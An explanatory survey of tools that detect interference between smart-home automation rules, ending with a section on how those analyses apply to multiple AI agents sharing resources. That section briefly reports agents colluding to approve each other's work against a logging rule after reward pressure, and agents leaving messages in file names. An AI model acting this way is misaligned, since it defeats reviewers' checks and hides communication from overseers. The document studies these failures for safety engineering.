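iRuler, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, puts all the rules into one model. Each device is an object with attributes, such as a heater whose switch is on or off, and each room has its own temperature. The model expresses every change in the form l → r, meaning that a state matching the pattern l can turn into one matching r. This is called rewriting logic, and Wang and colleagues use a language for it named Maude. Often several changes are possible from the same state. The model checker tries each of them, so it covers different orders of events.

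In a small example, an air conditioner has a set point S and a sensor reads the temperature T. The model allows three changes:

- If the air conditioner is off and T > S, it turns on.
- If it is on and T ≤ S, it turns off.
- The clock advances by one unit and the temperature takes some new value T′.

iRuler also treats the temperature as a variable, so one state in its model can represent every temperature above the set point. As iRuler follows a path, it collects constraints such as T > S and abandons the path if a solver finds that no temperature satisfies them all. The solver thus rules out impossible sequences of states for the whole house, whereas HomeGuard uses its solver to compare two rules and joins the results afterwards.

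Wang and colleagues then ask whether the air conditioner can be on while the room is no warmer than the set point. It can under the three changes above. The air conditioner turns on in a hot room, the clock advances, and the room is cool before the air conditioner has turned off. Most residents wouldn't mind, since it turns off at the next step.

Harmless moments like this make it useful to check what happens over time as well as which states are possible. iRuler can check statements such as "if the room is above the set point, the air conditioner will eventually come on". Yu and Liu call this a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, as opposed to a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. In one case of device disabling, one rule should turn a heater off above 29 °C, but another, linked to the wrong outlet, cuts power to the temperature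 sensor's hub at 25 °C. A requirement that the heater eventually turns off would expose the mistake.

A model checker's negative result also has limits. In the air-conditioner example, iRuler searches to a depth of 15 steps, so a result of "no solution" doesn't rule out a problem after step 15. The longest loop that Wang and colleagues found contained nine rules, which could take more than 15 steps in a model where time also has to pass between rules. They also gave temperature a limited set of values and left out delays and continuous change, so their model is better suited to finding that a heater can cause a window to open than to finding that the window opens too early.

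### A harm without a chain

In a second constructed example, a washing machine, a coffee machine and a garden pump each draw 1 kW from a circuit that trips above 2.5 kW. One rule starts the washing machine when electricity gets cheap, another turns on the coffee machine when the resident's alarm clock rings, and a third runs the pump when the soil is dry. Any two appliances together draw 2 kW, which is safe. On a dry morning with cheap electricity, all three run at once, draw 3 kW and trip the breaker. If the freezer is on the same circuit, the food inside may spoil.

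Comparing the rules in pairs doesn't reveal this, because they control different devices and none affects another's trigger or condition. Even if HomeGuard's table of effects included power consumption, the tool would find no conflict, because it checks for opposite effects and all three appliances raise consumption. Transitive analysis doesn't reveal it either, because the graph has three rules and no arrows between them.

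Both database guarantees apply to this house. The rules eventually stop because the graph has no cycle, and the order in which they run doesn't matter because every pair commutes. Together, the guarantees prove that once all three triggers have occurred, the rules will create a demand for 3 kW, whichever appliance starts first.

The missing fact is the 2.5 kW limit, which comes from the wiring and isn't in any rule. A tool can find the problem when a rule contains such a limit. For example, Chi and colleagues used HomeGuard to find a real case of the self-disabling air conditioner, because the trigger in one of the apps, EnergySaver, included the electricity threshold.

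An engineer could treat the breaker as a rule too, one that cuts the power when the load exceeds 2.5 kW. The graph would then have an arrow from each appliance to the breaker, but it would have the same arrows if the limit were 10 kW, because an arrow shows only that an appliance raises the load. A tool has to add up the loads to tell the two houses apart. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 when an appliance is on and 0 when it is off, the breaker trips when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 2.5, and a solver quickly finds that this happens only when all three appliances are on. IoTSeer adds up physical effects such as noise in this way.

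Checking every group of three rules would also find the overload, but it would miss others. If four 1 kW appliances share a 3.5 kW limit, any three can run together safely, but all four trip the breaker. The same is true of n 1 kW appliances and a limit of n − 0.5 kW, so whatever size of group a tool checks, a larger group can cause harm that the tool misses.

### How the work grows

A house with n rules has n! / (k! (n − k)!) groups of k rules. With 50 rules, there are 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples, 230,300 groups of four, and more than 10¹⁵ groups of all sizes.

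Chi and colleagues ran HomeGuard on a Samsung Galaxy S8, a 2017 phone, and checking two rules for every category of interference took at most 1,156 milliseconds. At that speed, checking all 1,225 pairs among 50 rules would take about 24 minutes. If larger groups took no longer than a pair, checking every triple would take over six hours, and checking groups of every size would take about 40 million years. Pairs are quicker in practice because HomeGuard rules out most of them before it needs the solver. Adding one rule to a house with 49 requires 49 new comparisons, which would take less than a minute.

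A tool can follow chains without checking every triple of rules. Fifty rules can have at most 2,500 arrows between them, including arrows from a rule to itself, and a search for everything one rule can set off needs to follow each arrow only once, so transitive analysis is practical even when chains are long. Adding up electrical loads is also easy once somebody has supplied the limit. A tool needs to check every group only when nobody knows what kind of combined harm to look for.

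Model checking takes more computation, because every device that can be on or off doubles the number of possible states. Twenty such devices have more than a million combinations, and iRuler treats each one as a possible starting point. Researchers have reduced this work in several ways. iRuler advances the clock directly to the next time that appears in a rule, so if one timer is set for 8 am and another for 9 am, it skips the minutes in between. Alhanahnah and colleagues remove the parts of an app's code that don't affect what its devices do. Yu and Liu divide the rules into smaller models and reduce the number of values each variable can take, which made their checks at least 60,000 times faster.

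Dividing the rules can hide a fault if the division ignores something they share. The rules for the washing machine, coffee machine and pump don't trigger one another, so a tool that groups rules by their triggers and conditions would put them into three models, none of which would contain an overload. To keep the rules together, the tool would have to treat the shared circuit as a connection between them.

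### False alarms

A graph without cycles proves that the rules will eventually stop triggering each other, but only if it has an arrow for every way one rule can trigger another in the real house. Because a missing arrow can hide a loop and an extra one can only cause a false alarm, a designer who wants a guarantee draws an arrow wherever one rule might trigger another, a practice called over-approximation.

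The analysis can report many connections that don't exist. IFTTT doesn't publish the code behind its services, so Wang and colleagues first assumed that any action in a service could set off any trigger in the same service. This produced 6,637 connections, many of them absurd. For example, SmartThings has an action that locks a door and a trigger for rising humidity, so the analysis connected locking the door to rising humidity.

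They then trained a program to predict from the written descriptions whether an action could cause a trigger. It compares the verbs and objects in the two descriptions, so "turn off the air conditioner" matches "the air conditioner is turned off". They considered it safer to keep a false connection than to lose a real one, so they tuned the program to keep as many real ones as possible. Their preferred version removed 72% of the false connections but also about 9% of the real ones. The resulting graph is far more useful for finding faults, but the absence of cycles no longer proves that the rules stop, since a missing connection could complete a loop.

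Some false alarms occur because IFTTT keeps applets' filter code private, so the analysis misses the conditions in that code. Wang and colleagues also assumed that every action that might trigger a rule does so, and that any change in the environment is large enough to trigger one. Under these assumptions, a heater that warms a room from 15 °C to 18 °C is counted as triggering a rule set for 30 °C.

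Baralis and Widom also removed false arrows, but kept the guarantee. They deleted the arrow between the two bank rules only after proving that a rate of 0% could never fall between 1% and 2%. They could prove this because they had the exact text of both rules, including the number the first one writes. Wang and colleagues had only a sentence describing what each action was supposed to do, so they had to estimate which arrows were real.

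## What scans of published rules and tests on devices found

Researchers have run these tools on thousands of published rules and found possible faults in a large share of them. They knew much less about which rules people run together in real homes. IFTTT keeps each user's rules private, and Wang and colleagues knew of no public dataset of these combinations. Each group therefore had to choose which rules to combine, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

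### Scans of published rules

Chi and colleagues started with the 182 apps in SmartThings' public repository and excluded 36 that contain no rules of their own, leaving 146 apps with 1,107 rules. Two apps may interfere in one house but not in another, depending on whether they use the same device and whether one app's device physically affects the other's sensor. For example, a lamp affects a light sensor only if the two are close enough. HomeGuard covered both possibilities for each condition. It found 663 instances of interference, involving 101 of the 146 apps (69%).

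An app counts towards the 69% if its rules could interfere with at least one other rule in the repository under some arrangement of devices, which is an easy condition to meet. The 146 apps form 10,585 pairs, so even if every instance of interference came from a different pair, about 94% of the pairs would have none. A resident who installs a handful of these apps may well have no interference.

The most common type was two rules with different triggers sending opposite commands to one device. This is often harmless, as when one rule unlocks the front door when the resident comes home and another locks it at 11 pm. But one pair of apps in the repository can leave a home unlocked. The first app locks the door when the resident leaves. The second gives the resident a phone button that switches appliances and locks to the opposite state. A resident who leaves home and then taps the button to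 lock the door will unlock it, because the first app has already locked it.

To separate such cases, HomeGuard rates each instance as high, medium or low risk. The ratings depend partly on which commands the repository's security apps issue. These apps usually lock doors rather than unlock them, so HomeGuard rates interference that unlocks a door as high risk and interference that locks one as low risk. Simple chains produced the most high-risk instances. Fewer apps had high-risk instances than had medium- or low-risk ones, so a resident concerned only with serious problems has fewer warnings to read.

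IFTTT publishes how many times users have installed each applet, but not who has installed what. Wang and colleagues used these counts to build plausible synthetic homes from 315,393 applets collected in October 2018. For each home, they started at a random point in their graph of which applets can trigger which, then followed links at random, favouring popular applets, until they had enough rules. They ran 50 trials for each home size they tried, from 2 to 60 rules. iRuler found at least one potential fault in 66% of these homes.

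Several features of this design probably raise the figure. Following links groups applets that can trigger each other, even if no real resident would install them together. The 66% also combines small homes with very large ones, and homes with more than 15 rules averaged at least one loop each. The most common fault was a duplicated action, which often meant only that different people had published applets for the same job. But iRuler may also have missed some faults, because it couldn't check for bypassed or blocked conditions without the filter code, and its graph lacked some real links.

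Nobody ran the rules in these homes, and iRuler had no data on the thresholds users had set. A potential fault therefore means that a combination of published rules could go wrong under some settings. It isn't evidence that anyone has installed that combination or been harmed by it.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more realistic method, assuming that people who publish applets use all of their own. Almost every author's set of rules then had at least one fault. With duplicates left out, the figure fell to about one in five among authors with at least ten rules. Even this may be too high, since some authors probably don't run everything they publish.

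The scan also found that about 65% of the applets had an action that could set off another rule through a shared service, but only 3% had one that could do so through the environment. Implicit chains, such as the one between the heater and the window, are therefore a small share of the possible chains on IFTTT, though they may be the hardest for a resident to notice.

Most faults were short. Reverted actions were usually one or two steps apart, and most loops had two or three rules. Checking pairs of rules would find many of these, but some faults were much longer. One revert in a home with 26 applets was five steps long, and one duplicate in a home with 38 was at the end of a chain of eight.

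Even a short fault can be hard to notice. In one example, a rule arms a burglar alarm at 10 am and keeps it armed until the resident's phone joins the home WiFi. Another rule turns off the WiFi at 9:55 am. The alarm then arms while the resident is at home, and the phone can't connect to disarm it.

Alhanahnah and colleagues divided 3,732 SmartThings apps and IFTTT applets at random into 622 bundles of six, without trying to imitate popular choices, and used IoTCOM to check them for both digital and physical interactions. The analysis failed on one bundle. It reported 2,883 violations in the other 621, and 450 of those bundles violated at least one safety property. In one bundle, an app unlocks the door when it detects smoke so that people can get out, and another app locks any door left unlocked.

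They then repeated the scan on 989 other applets in 123 bundles of eight, and only 22 bundles had a violation. Larger bundles give rules more chances to interfere, so the lower rate probably comes from the applets themselves or from how well the tool could interpret them.

| Scan | Rules combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | every pair among 146 apps | 69% of apps could interfere |
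| Wang and colleagues | synthetic homes of 2 to 60 applets | 66% of homes had a potential fault |
| Alhanahnah and colleagues | random bundles of six | 72% of bundles had a violation |
| Alhanahnah and colleagues | random bundles of eight, other applets | 18% of bundles had a violation |

The first three percentages measure different things, so they don't confirm one another. The first is a share of apps in a store, the others are shares of invented homes, and each tool checks for its own list of faults. Yu and Liu instead report a count, 533 violations among 1,108 apps from SmartThings and IFTTT, with no homes involved.

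### How many of the warnings were correct

Alhanahnah and colleagues checked IoTCOM's warnings by reading the rules in 30 of the 622 bundles. The tool had found about 95% of the real violations (its recall), but only 48% of its warnings were correct (its precision). If the 30 bundles are typical, about 1,400 of the 2,883 reported violations are real.

IoTCOM had done far better on a standard set of test apps, finding 15 of 16 known violations with no false alarms. But the set was small, and Alhanahnah and colleagues had written three of its six bundles themselves because the existing ones contained no physical interactions. All the apps were also written for SmartThings, whereas many of the errors in the larger scan came from IFTTT. For example, the IFTTT service for Android phones uses the same identifier for joining a WiFi network, changing the volume and sending a notification, so IoTCOM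 can mistake one for another.

In one of the 30 bundles, IoTCOM reported both a real chain and a false one. One applet sends a notification when it rains, and another turns on a basement dehumidifier when a notification arrives. IoTCOM correctly linked them. It also wrongly reported that notifications from other applets would make the rain applet trigger itself repeatedly, but that applet responds only to one weather service.

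Alhanahnah and colleagues also ran 18 of the reported conflicts in a simulator and reproduced 17. The simulator could handle only some kinds of conflict, and each run used the settings that had led to the warning. The result shows that those 17 conflicts can occur under those settings, which doesn't contradict the low precision among the 30 bundles.

The measured accuracy of the other tools is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues calculated the 72% reduction in iRuler's false links on all the services they had labelled, including those they had used to train its language analysis. One author spent about 40 hours reading descriptions to produce the labels, and a second spent 5 hours checking them. Neither had the devices to test whether the links were real.

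In 2018, Chi and colleagues reported that HomeGuard's first version extracted the rules correctly from 124 of the 146 apps. Some of the failures involved unusual devices, such as a pet feeder. After fixing these problems, they reported that HomeGuard could extract the rules from all 146, but they had no new apps to test the improved version on.

The tools also vary widely in speed. HomeGuard adds an average of 2.7 seconds to installing an app. In a test on 11 bundles, IoTCOM averaged 11.9 minutes per bundle, with a range of 3 seconds to 105 minutes. An older tool, IoTSan, averaged 217 minutes on the same bundles. IoTCOM is slower than HomeGuard largely because it searches every configuration an app allows, while HomeGuard compares rules under the settings the resident has chosen. A 12-minute wait might be acceptable for somebody who rarely installs an app, but less so for somebody trying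 out different settings.

### Tests on devices

The race over the window, in which the same two rules produced four different outcomes, was one of the earliest tests of whether predicted interference occurs on a running platform. The devices Chi and colleagues bought for their 2018 paper included light bulbs and electrical outlets but no window opener, so they may have simulated the window. The 2020 version of the paper describes the same experiment with a light. When a door opened, one app turned the light on and another turned it off, with the same four outcomes. They don't report how often each outcome occurred, so the test shows that the result is unpredictable but not how likely the bad outcomes are.

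For the 2020 paper, Chi and colleagues also set up 24 real devices and installed 18 apps that HomeGuard had flagged. They grouped the apps into ten sets that together covered all ten types of interference in that version of their classification. The predicted interference occurred in nine of the sets.

One of the nine was a chain of three apps. The first turned on an oven and a fan when it detected motion, the second put the home into "party" mode when the oven came on, and the third unlocked the door in party mode. Motion near a sensor therefore unlocked the door. Chi and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a burglar could exploit such a chain by fooling the motion sensor with a laser.

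The set that failed shows that interference can depend on details of the platform. When a door opened, one app turned off some lights, and another turned on a light if the room was darker than 10 lux. HomeGuard predicted that the first app could darken the room in time to affect the second app's check. This never happened, because the second app checked the brightness before the room darkened.

In another set, the same kind of interference happened every time. One app changed the home's mode when it detected motion, and another checked the mode one second after the motion. The interference still always occurred when Chi and colleagues reduced the delay to zero, but it never occurred when they removed the second app's scheduling command. Even with no delay, that command put the check in a queue, which gave the first app time to change the mode. A tool would need to know how SmartThings handles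 this queue to predict the result, because it can't be worked out from the apps' triggers, conditions and actions.

Yu and Liu identified nine types of interference by modelling delays, slow changes and wiring, then confirmed all nine on two commercial platforms. These tests are useful because such faults depend heavily on how a platform behaves. But they show only that each type can occur, and a researcher trying to produce a fault can choose delays and thresholds that a resident would rarely choose.

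Tests of physical interactions are harder to generalise because they depend on the room. In one set of apps that Chi and colleagues tested, a humidifier came on below 30% humidity and went off above 50%, while a ventilator did the opposite. The two apps triggered each other, as HomeGuard had predicted. In another set, a lamp and a light sensor formed a loop. A weaker humidifier might have prevented the first loop, and a sensor further from the lamp might have prevented the second.

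Much of the work on heat, light and sound predicts interactions without measuring them. IoTMon, which Ding and Hu published in 2018, looks for chains through physical channels, but Alhanahnah and colleagues describe it as a purely static analysis that covers rules' triggers and leaves out their conditions. IoTCOM includes conditions, but it only maps each kind of device to the quantities it can affect. This mapping can overstate the number of links because it leaves out how strong the effects are.

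Yu and colleagues gave TAPFixer a range of estimated speeds for each effect a device has on a room, instead of a single value, since a heater will warm one room faster than another. They warn that these estimates may become less accurate as the home changes. Any tool that relies on measurements would have the same problem, because moving a heater or leaving a door open could make the measurements out of date.

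In all these device tests, researchers chose rules that they expected to interfere, so the tests can reveal false alarms but not faults that the tools missed. Finding missed faults would require running rules that a tool had judged safe.

### Blocking commands and repairing rules

A warning leaves the resident to decide what to do. Two other approaches are to block a harmful command as it happens and to change the rules beforehand.

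IoTGuard, a tool that Celik, Tan and McDaniel published in 2019, takes the first approach by adding code to apps that enforces safety policies while they run. For example, such a tool could enforce IoTSeer's policy on closed windows and stop the last step of the burglar's chain. It acts on what is happening in the house, so it doesn't have to predict whether the room will get hot enough.

Chi and colleagues object that IoTGuard, like several tools that check apps in advance, relies on users to specify their safety requirements correctly and completely. A missing safety policy would let a harmful command through, and a badly written one could block an important command. For example, a policy that keeps the front door locked at night could stop an app from unlocking it during a fire.

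Yu and colleagues add that blocking a command leaves the faulty rules in place, so the system has to keep monitoring them. In one of their examples, a fan is clearing carbon dioxide from a room when another rule turns it off too early. A run-time tool can block that command, but the same conflict may return the next day.

TAPFixer instead tries to repair the rules before anyone uses them. Suppose the requirement is that the heater must be off when nobody is home. The tool finds a repair in four steps:

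1. A model checker searches for a sequence of events that leaves the heater on in an empty house.
2. TAPFixer loosens its model of the rules, so that the model includes behaviour that the existing rules don't allow.
3. It reverses the requirement and asks the model checker whether the heater is always on when nobody is home. Any sequence that breaks this reversed requirement has the heater off in an empty house, so it may suggest a repair.
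4. It discards sequences that could not really happen and turns a remaining one into a change to the rules.

In this example, TAPFixer proposes turning the heater off when the resident leaves and adding a condition to an existing rule so that rule runs only when the resident is home.

Yu and colleagues tested TAPFixer on 1,177 rules and 53 requirements, and it repaired an average of 86.65% of the faults it found. They also ran a study with 23 home-automation users, and say it shows that the repairs are useful in practice. But a repair can meet a requirement without doing what the resident wants. For example, a resident who likes to come home to a warm house couldn't do so if the heater could run only when they were there. TAPFixer can't account for that preference unless someone includes it in the requirements.

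Yu and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by first repairing as many faults as possible, then using a run-time tool for events no one can predict, such as a person operating a device by hand. With fewer faults left, the run-time tool would need fewer policies and less computation.

### Language models with a map of the home

More recent work uses language models to find conflicts and explain them to residents. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives a language model a knowledge graph, a network of the devices, rules and physical conditions in a home, with labelled arrows between them. One kind of arrow shows what affects what.

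In their example, a security camera gets its power from a smart plug. One rule turns off the plug at night to save energy, and another turns on the camera when everyone is away. Neither rule mentions the other's device, so a language model given only the rules can't detect that the first can disable the camera. In the graph, an arrow connects the plug to the camera, and the model can follow it.

SHACR first retrieves the part of the graph that describes one apartment. The language model looks for conflicts in it, explains each one and proposes a repair from a short list of permitted changes, such as adding a condition to a rule. The model isn't allowed to delete a rule or invent a device. A person must approve the repair. The system then makes it and checks whether the two rules still contradict each other.

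Marghalani and colleagues tested how well SHACR detects conflicts, using 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. They adapted the rules from public repositories and documentation, and 88 of the rules were part of a conflict. They compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the graph, and tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

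| Examples given to the model | Claude with graph | Claude with rules only | Gemini with rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Three conflicts | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Three conflicts and four harmless cases | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Without examples, the graph reduced Claude's errors from 60 to 38. Missed conflicts fell from 46 to 18, while false alarms rose from 14 to 20. Adding the harmless examples then eliminated the false alarms.

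Without examples, the model found 89% of direct contradictions but only 52% of conflicts that passed through temperature, light or another feature of the environment. It missed these environmental conflicts mostly in apartments with long chains, where it had to follow several arrows and then judge whether the result was unwanted.

Marghalani and colleagues also reimplemented two older detectors that use neither a language model nor a graph. The better one had an F1 score of 0.54. It found essentially all of the direct contradictions but none of the other conflicts, which made up more than half the total.

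The score of 0.95 is probably too high. Marghalani and colleagues chose the harmless examples to correct mistakes that SHACR had made on these apartments, then tested it on the same 203 rules. They acknowledge that the absence of false alarms may not carry over to real homes. The graph also contained the wiring and physical effects behind many of the conflicts, and a real resident might not know or record these.

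They conclude that the graph matters more than the choice of language model, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. The version without the graph received only the text of the rules, so it lacked the facts about wiring and physical effects as well as the graph's structure. A fairer test of the structure would give both versions the same facts, one as a graph and the other as ordinary sentences. Both language models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better in either version. But even a much better model couldn't reliably tell which plug powers the camera without being told.

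Marghalani and colleagues created their own test apartments because they knew of no public benchmark for conflicts in large smart buildings. Wang and colleagues had also had to invent homes seven years earlier. The scans therefore cover many rules but do not show how often residents are harmed, while the device tests show real effects in a few homes that researchers had set up to produce them. Measuring the rate of harm would require records from ordinary homes showing which rules ran together, what the devices did and whether the residents had wanted it.

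## Which assumptions of rule analysis hold for AI agents

An AI agent has rough equivalents of a rule's trigger, condition and action: something starts it, it relies on facts it has read, and it changes things through tool calls. Because its configuration usually fixes only the start, researchers work with something coarser. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, describe an agent's task by its footprint, meaning the set R of items it reads and the set W of items it writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes an item that the other reads or writes:

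W₁ ∩ (R₂ ∪ W₂) ≠ ∅ or W₂ ∩ (R₁ ∪ W₁) ≠ ∅

This test detects an overlap but not its effects. The seven categories of Chi and colleagues help identify those effects, although some categories fit agents better than others.

### The seven categories with agents in place of rules

| Category | A case with two agents | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator race | Both overwrite the same configuration key | Exact, but the agents needn't start together |
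| Goal conflict | One cuts spending while the other adds spare servers | Loose |
| Covert triggering | One opens a ticket, and new tickets start the other | Exact if the configuration declares the trigger |
| Self disabling | One adds a server, and the higher bill starts another that removes it | Exact if the configuration declares the trigger |
| Loop triggering | Each starts when the other changes a setting, and changes it back | Exact if the configuration declares both triggers |
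| Enabling condition | One marks a server as unused, and the other deletes unused servers | Loose |
| Disabling condition | One deletes a function that the other's new code calls | Loose |

A race between agents can last much longer than a race between rules. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models an agent's operation as a read, a generation phase in which the model works out what to do, and a write. Another agent can change the same item at any point between the read and the write, so two agents that start ten minutes apart can still race. Chi and colleagues, by contrast, define the race for two rules with the same trigger.

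The type of interference also depends on how the agents write data. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a blind write, which sets a value regardless of what was there before, from a read-modify-write, which builds on the old value. Most commands to household devices are blind writes. If two agents overwrite the same configuration key, one change is lost, as in an actuator race. If both append a refund to a list of payments, the entries don't contradict each other, but the customer gets two refunds. This is closer to the duplicated action Wang and colleagues describe.

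The analysis of goal conflicts carries over to AI agents loosely, because HomeGuard relies on a table of what each command raises or lowers, and nobody has such a table for a task like "tidy up the billing code". An agent's instructions do often state its goal, though, which most household rules don't. *A Conflict-Aware Resource Management Framework for the Computing Continuum* (2025) separates agents that keep overriding each other's configurations from settings that slow a system down or exhaust its memory. The first resembles a race or loop, and the second resembles a goal conflict. Although its agents are written specifications rather than language models, the framework identifies both kinds while the system is running.

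A loop can also raise a value each time it runs. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how two Amazon sellers' programs priced the same book in 2011. One set its price to 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price to 1.270589 times the first's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.268. The price eventually reached $23 million. Starting from $35, the price of a second-hand copy, it would pass that amount in fewer than 60 rounds. Anyone with both formulas could have predicted this by multiplying the two factors. That method might not work for two AI agents, because they might not use fixed factors to set prices.

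The two condition categories change most for agents. A platform checks a rule's condition when the rule runs, so making the condition false stops the rule. An agent relies on a value it read earlier, and Lyu and colleagues point out that the old value stays in its context until it reads again or is notified of the change. An agent can therefore keep working from an outdated value after a change that would have stopped a rule.

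Mraz and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent removes an outdated attribute from a central component, and three others then update separate parts of the code that use the component. One of the three writes code that still reads the deleted attribute during debugging. The plan doesn't include this dependency, so every agent reports success and the fault appears only in the final tests. Running the agents in the right order doesn't prevent the fault, because the agent that needs the attribute already starts after the deletion.

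### What rule analysis takes for granted

Rule analysis assumes that a program's behaviour is finite and readable. HomeGuard searched each SmartApp's code for a closed list of 126 device commands and 21 sensitive platform functions. SmartApps could construct command names while running, but Samsung's reviewers made this easier to analyse by requiring developers to list the possible values first. An AI agent may also have only a few tools, but if one of them is a command line, it can run almost any program. Its choices come from a neural network, and nobody can trace every path through one as HomeGuard did through an app, so extracting rules this way fails. An analyst can still assume that the agent might make any permitted call in any order, but that rules out very few possible behaviours.

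**Declared triggers.** A configuration may declare what starts an agent, but during a run almost anything the agent reads can prompt an action. An agent sent to fix a slow website might read a comment about an expired certificate and renew the certificate. A tool that matches actions to declared triggers would not link the comment to the renewal. Searches make such links even harder to identify. Mraz and colleagues compare them to predicate reads in database research, which depend on a description instead of a fixed list. If an agent searches for servers without an owner, somebody can make the result out of date by creating another server without an owner.

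Rule analysis assumes that the effects of each action are known, but an agent's tool call can affect more than the item it names. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from cloud accounts. Deleting one resource can break another that depends on it, and two unrelated requests can be incompatible because together they exceed a quota. If nobody has recorded these effects, an analyst can't trace the implicit chains. This is probably the easiest assumption to restore, since tools are ordinary software and their makers can describe what they do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels each tool as pure calculation, reading, writing or irreversible change, and lists the items it reads and writes. If the labels are correct, a program can then prove that two calls don't interact, though such a label would not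 be much use for a command line.

Rule analysis assumes that rules have no memory, but some SmartApps saved a little information between runs. HomeGuard handled this by assuming the saved value could be anything. An agent's memory can hold pages of text, and if the analysis assumed that all of it could be anything, it would have to treat almost any behaviour as possible.

Memory also affects how agents behave together. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work under a rule requiring a complete log before approval. The log was too long for the channel between them, so the only correct verdict was to reject. A reward favoured approval, however, and the agents learned to approve anyway. They usually continued after the reward stopped, but returned to rejecting when their memory was wiped. The wipe did not change their instructions or permissions.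 A pairwise check of two new agents therefore may not apply to the same pair after they have worked together for a month.

Rule analysis assumes that rules don't react to interference. When a rule's command fails, the rule normally doesn't look for another way to succeed. Li and colleagues describe two agents working on one virtual machine, a server that exists as software. Agent A is to delete it permanently, and agent B is to delete it and create a replacement. If B deletes the machine first, A's deletion fails, and A retries until it deletes the replacement. If A goes first, B finds the machine missing and creates a new one. Either way, one agent undoes the other's work, and neither learns that the other exists. A model checker can explore both orders for fixed rules, but for agents its search of the possible states is incomplete unless it includes what each agent will do after an error.

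Rule analysis assumes that rules don't communicate. They affect each other only through devices and the environment, so a tool that models both covers every possible route. Agents can also leave messages in any text they share, including tickets, code comments and file names. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes OpenAI agents that left messages in file names in an internal package manager. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a system that prevents direct messages by strictly limiting each agent, which receives only the data in its own footprint and has no operation for contacting or observing another agent. One agent can influence another only by changing a field they share, but that field could still carry a message if it holds ordinary text. An analyst therefore can't safely assume that one agent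 has no influence on another if it can write text that the other reads.

**Independent errors.** A graph of rules doesn't need to assume that errors are independent, because it treats every rule as doing exactly what its text specifies. The assumption matters when an engineer adds a second check as a backup. Two checks that each miss one fault in ten will both miss about one in a hundred if their errors are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if they always miss the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) adds that agents can lose their independence before they interact, since copies of a model share its biases. Counting safeguards is therefore unreliable, because two approvals on a path to a dangerous action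 may give little more protection than one.

### Three agents on one cloud account

According to Li and colleagues, Microsoft, Amazon and Google already offer agents that operate and troubleshoot cloud systems. *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (2026) lists setting up resources, enforcing compliance and responding to incidents among the jobs of such agents. In a constructed example, a company runs three of them on one account:

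| Agent | Its job | Declared reads | Declared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Remove servers and backups that nobody needs | Servers, backups, owner tags | Servers, backups |
| Reliability | Keep the website running | Servers, backups, tickets | Servers |
| Compliance | Enforce the security policy | Firewall settings, logs, owner tags | Firewall settings, tickets |

The agents' permissions are much wider than this. All three may read servers, backups, owner tags, tickets, firewall settings and logs. The reliability and compliance agents may also change all of these, and the cost agent may change everything except the firewall settings. The company could tighten these permissions, but an agent that has to repair unforeseen failures needs fairly broad ones.

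A graph built from permissions alone has an arrow from one agent to another for each kind of item that the first may change and the second may read or change. Three agents make six ordered pairs, so with six kinds of item there are 36 possible arrows. The graph has 34 of them, 10 from the cost agent and 12 from each of the others. Every agent can affect every other, so there are loops throughout. Almost the only thing the graph rules out is a direct change to the firewall by the cost agent.

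Applying the same test to the declared footprints leaves four arrows:

- From cost to reliability through servers, because the cost agent may remove a server that the reliability agent added as a spare.
- From reliability to cost through servers, because a new spare may look unused. With the previous arrow, this makes a possible loop.
- From cost to reliability through backups, because the cost agent may delete the backup needed for a recovery.
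- From compliance to reliability through tickets, because a ticket about outdated software may lead the reliability agent to replace a server.

A person can read four arrows and decide what to do about each. Transitive analysis also becomes useful again. Suppose the compliance agent opens a ticket about a server, and the reliability agent builds an updated replacement but forgets the owner tag. The cost agent then deletes the new server because it appears to have no owner. The company could break this chain from compliance to reliability to cost by requiring an owner tag on every new server. The graph has no arrow between the cost and compliance agents, so the company could let them run at the same time.

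That last conclusion holds only if the declarations are complete. Suppose the compliance agent investigates a possible break-in and opens an old backup to see when a file changed. Its declared footprint doesn't include backups, so the graph has no arrow showing that the cost agent could delete the backup halfway through the investigation.

One remedy is to record what agents actually read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) does this by logging agents' web requests, but on the main workload the log captured only about 26% of what agents drew on in a single step. Also counting everything an agent had requested earlier in the session raised coverage, but Khan estimates that it was still below 70% of genuine reads. The other remedy is to block any access outside the declared footprint, which makes the declaration true but prevents the compliance agent from opening the backup even when it has good reason to.

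A declared footprint can also leave out a side effect. Suppose the compliance agent's tool for testing the firewall starts several temporary servers, and the account has a processor limit. During a surge of visitors, the reliability agent asks for more servers, and the provider refuses because the account has reached its limit. Nobody listed that limit in either footprint, so the two agents appear to share no resources. Li and colleagues warn that checks based only on resource names miss conflicts like this.

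Some harms require two changes together. Suppose the reliability agent restores a copy of the customer database to a test server to practise a recovery, and the compliance agent opens the test network to an outside auditor. Either change alone is safe, but together they expose the data. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that an ordinary graph of such steps can't represent this without an artificial node for the combination. Since neither change alone leads to exposure, the graph has no path to exposure from either one, so it has none from the two together.

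Spera's solution is an arrow that starts from several points at once, called a hyperedge:

({database copy on test server, test network open}, {customer data exposed})

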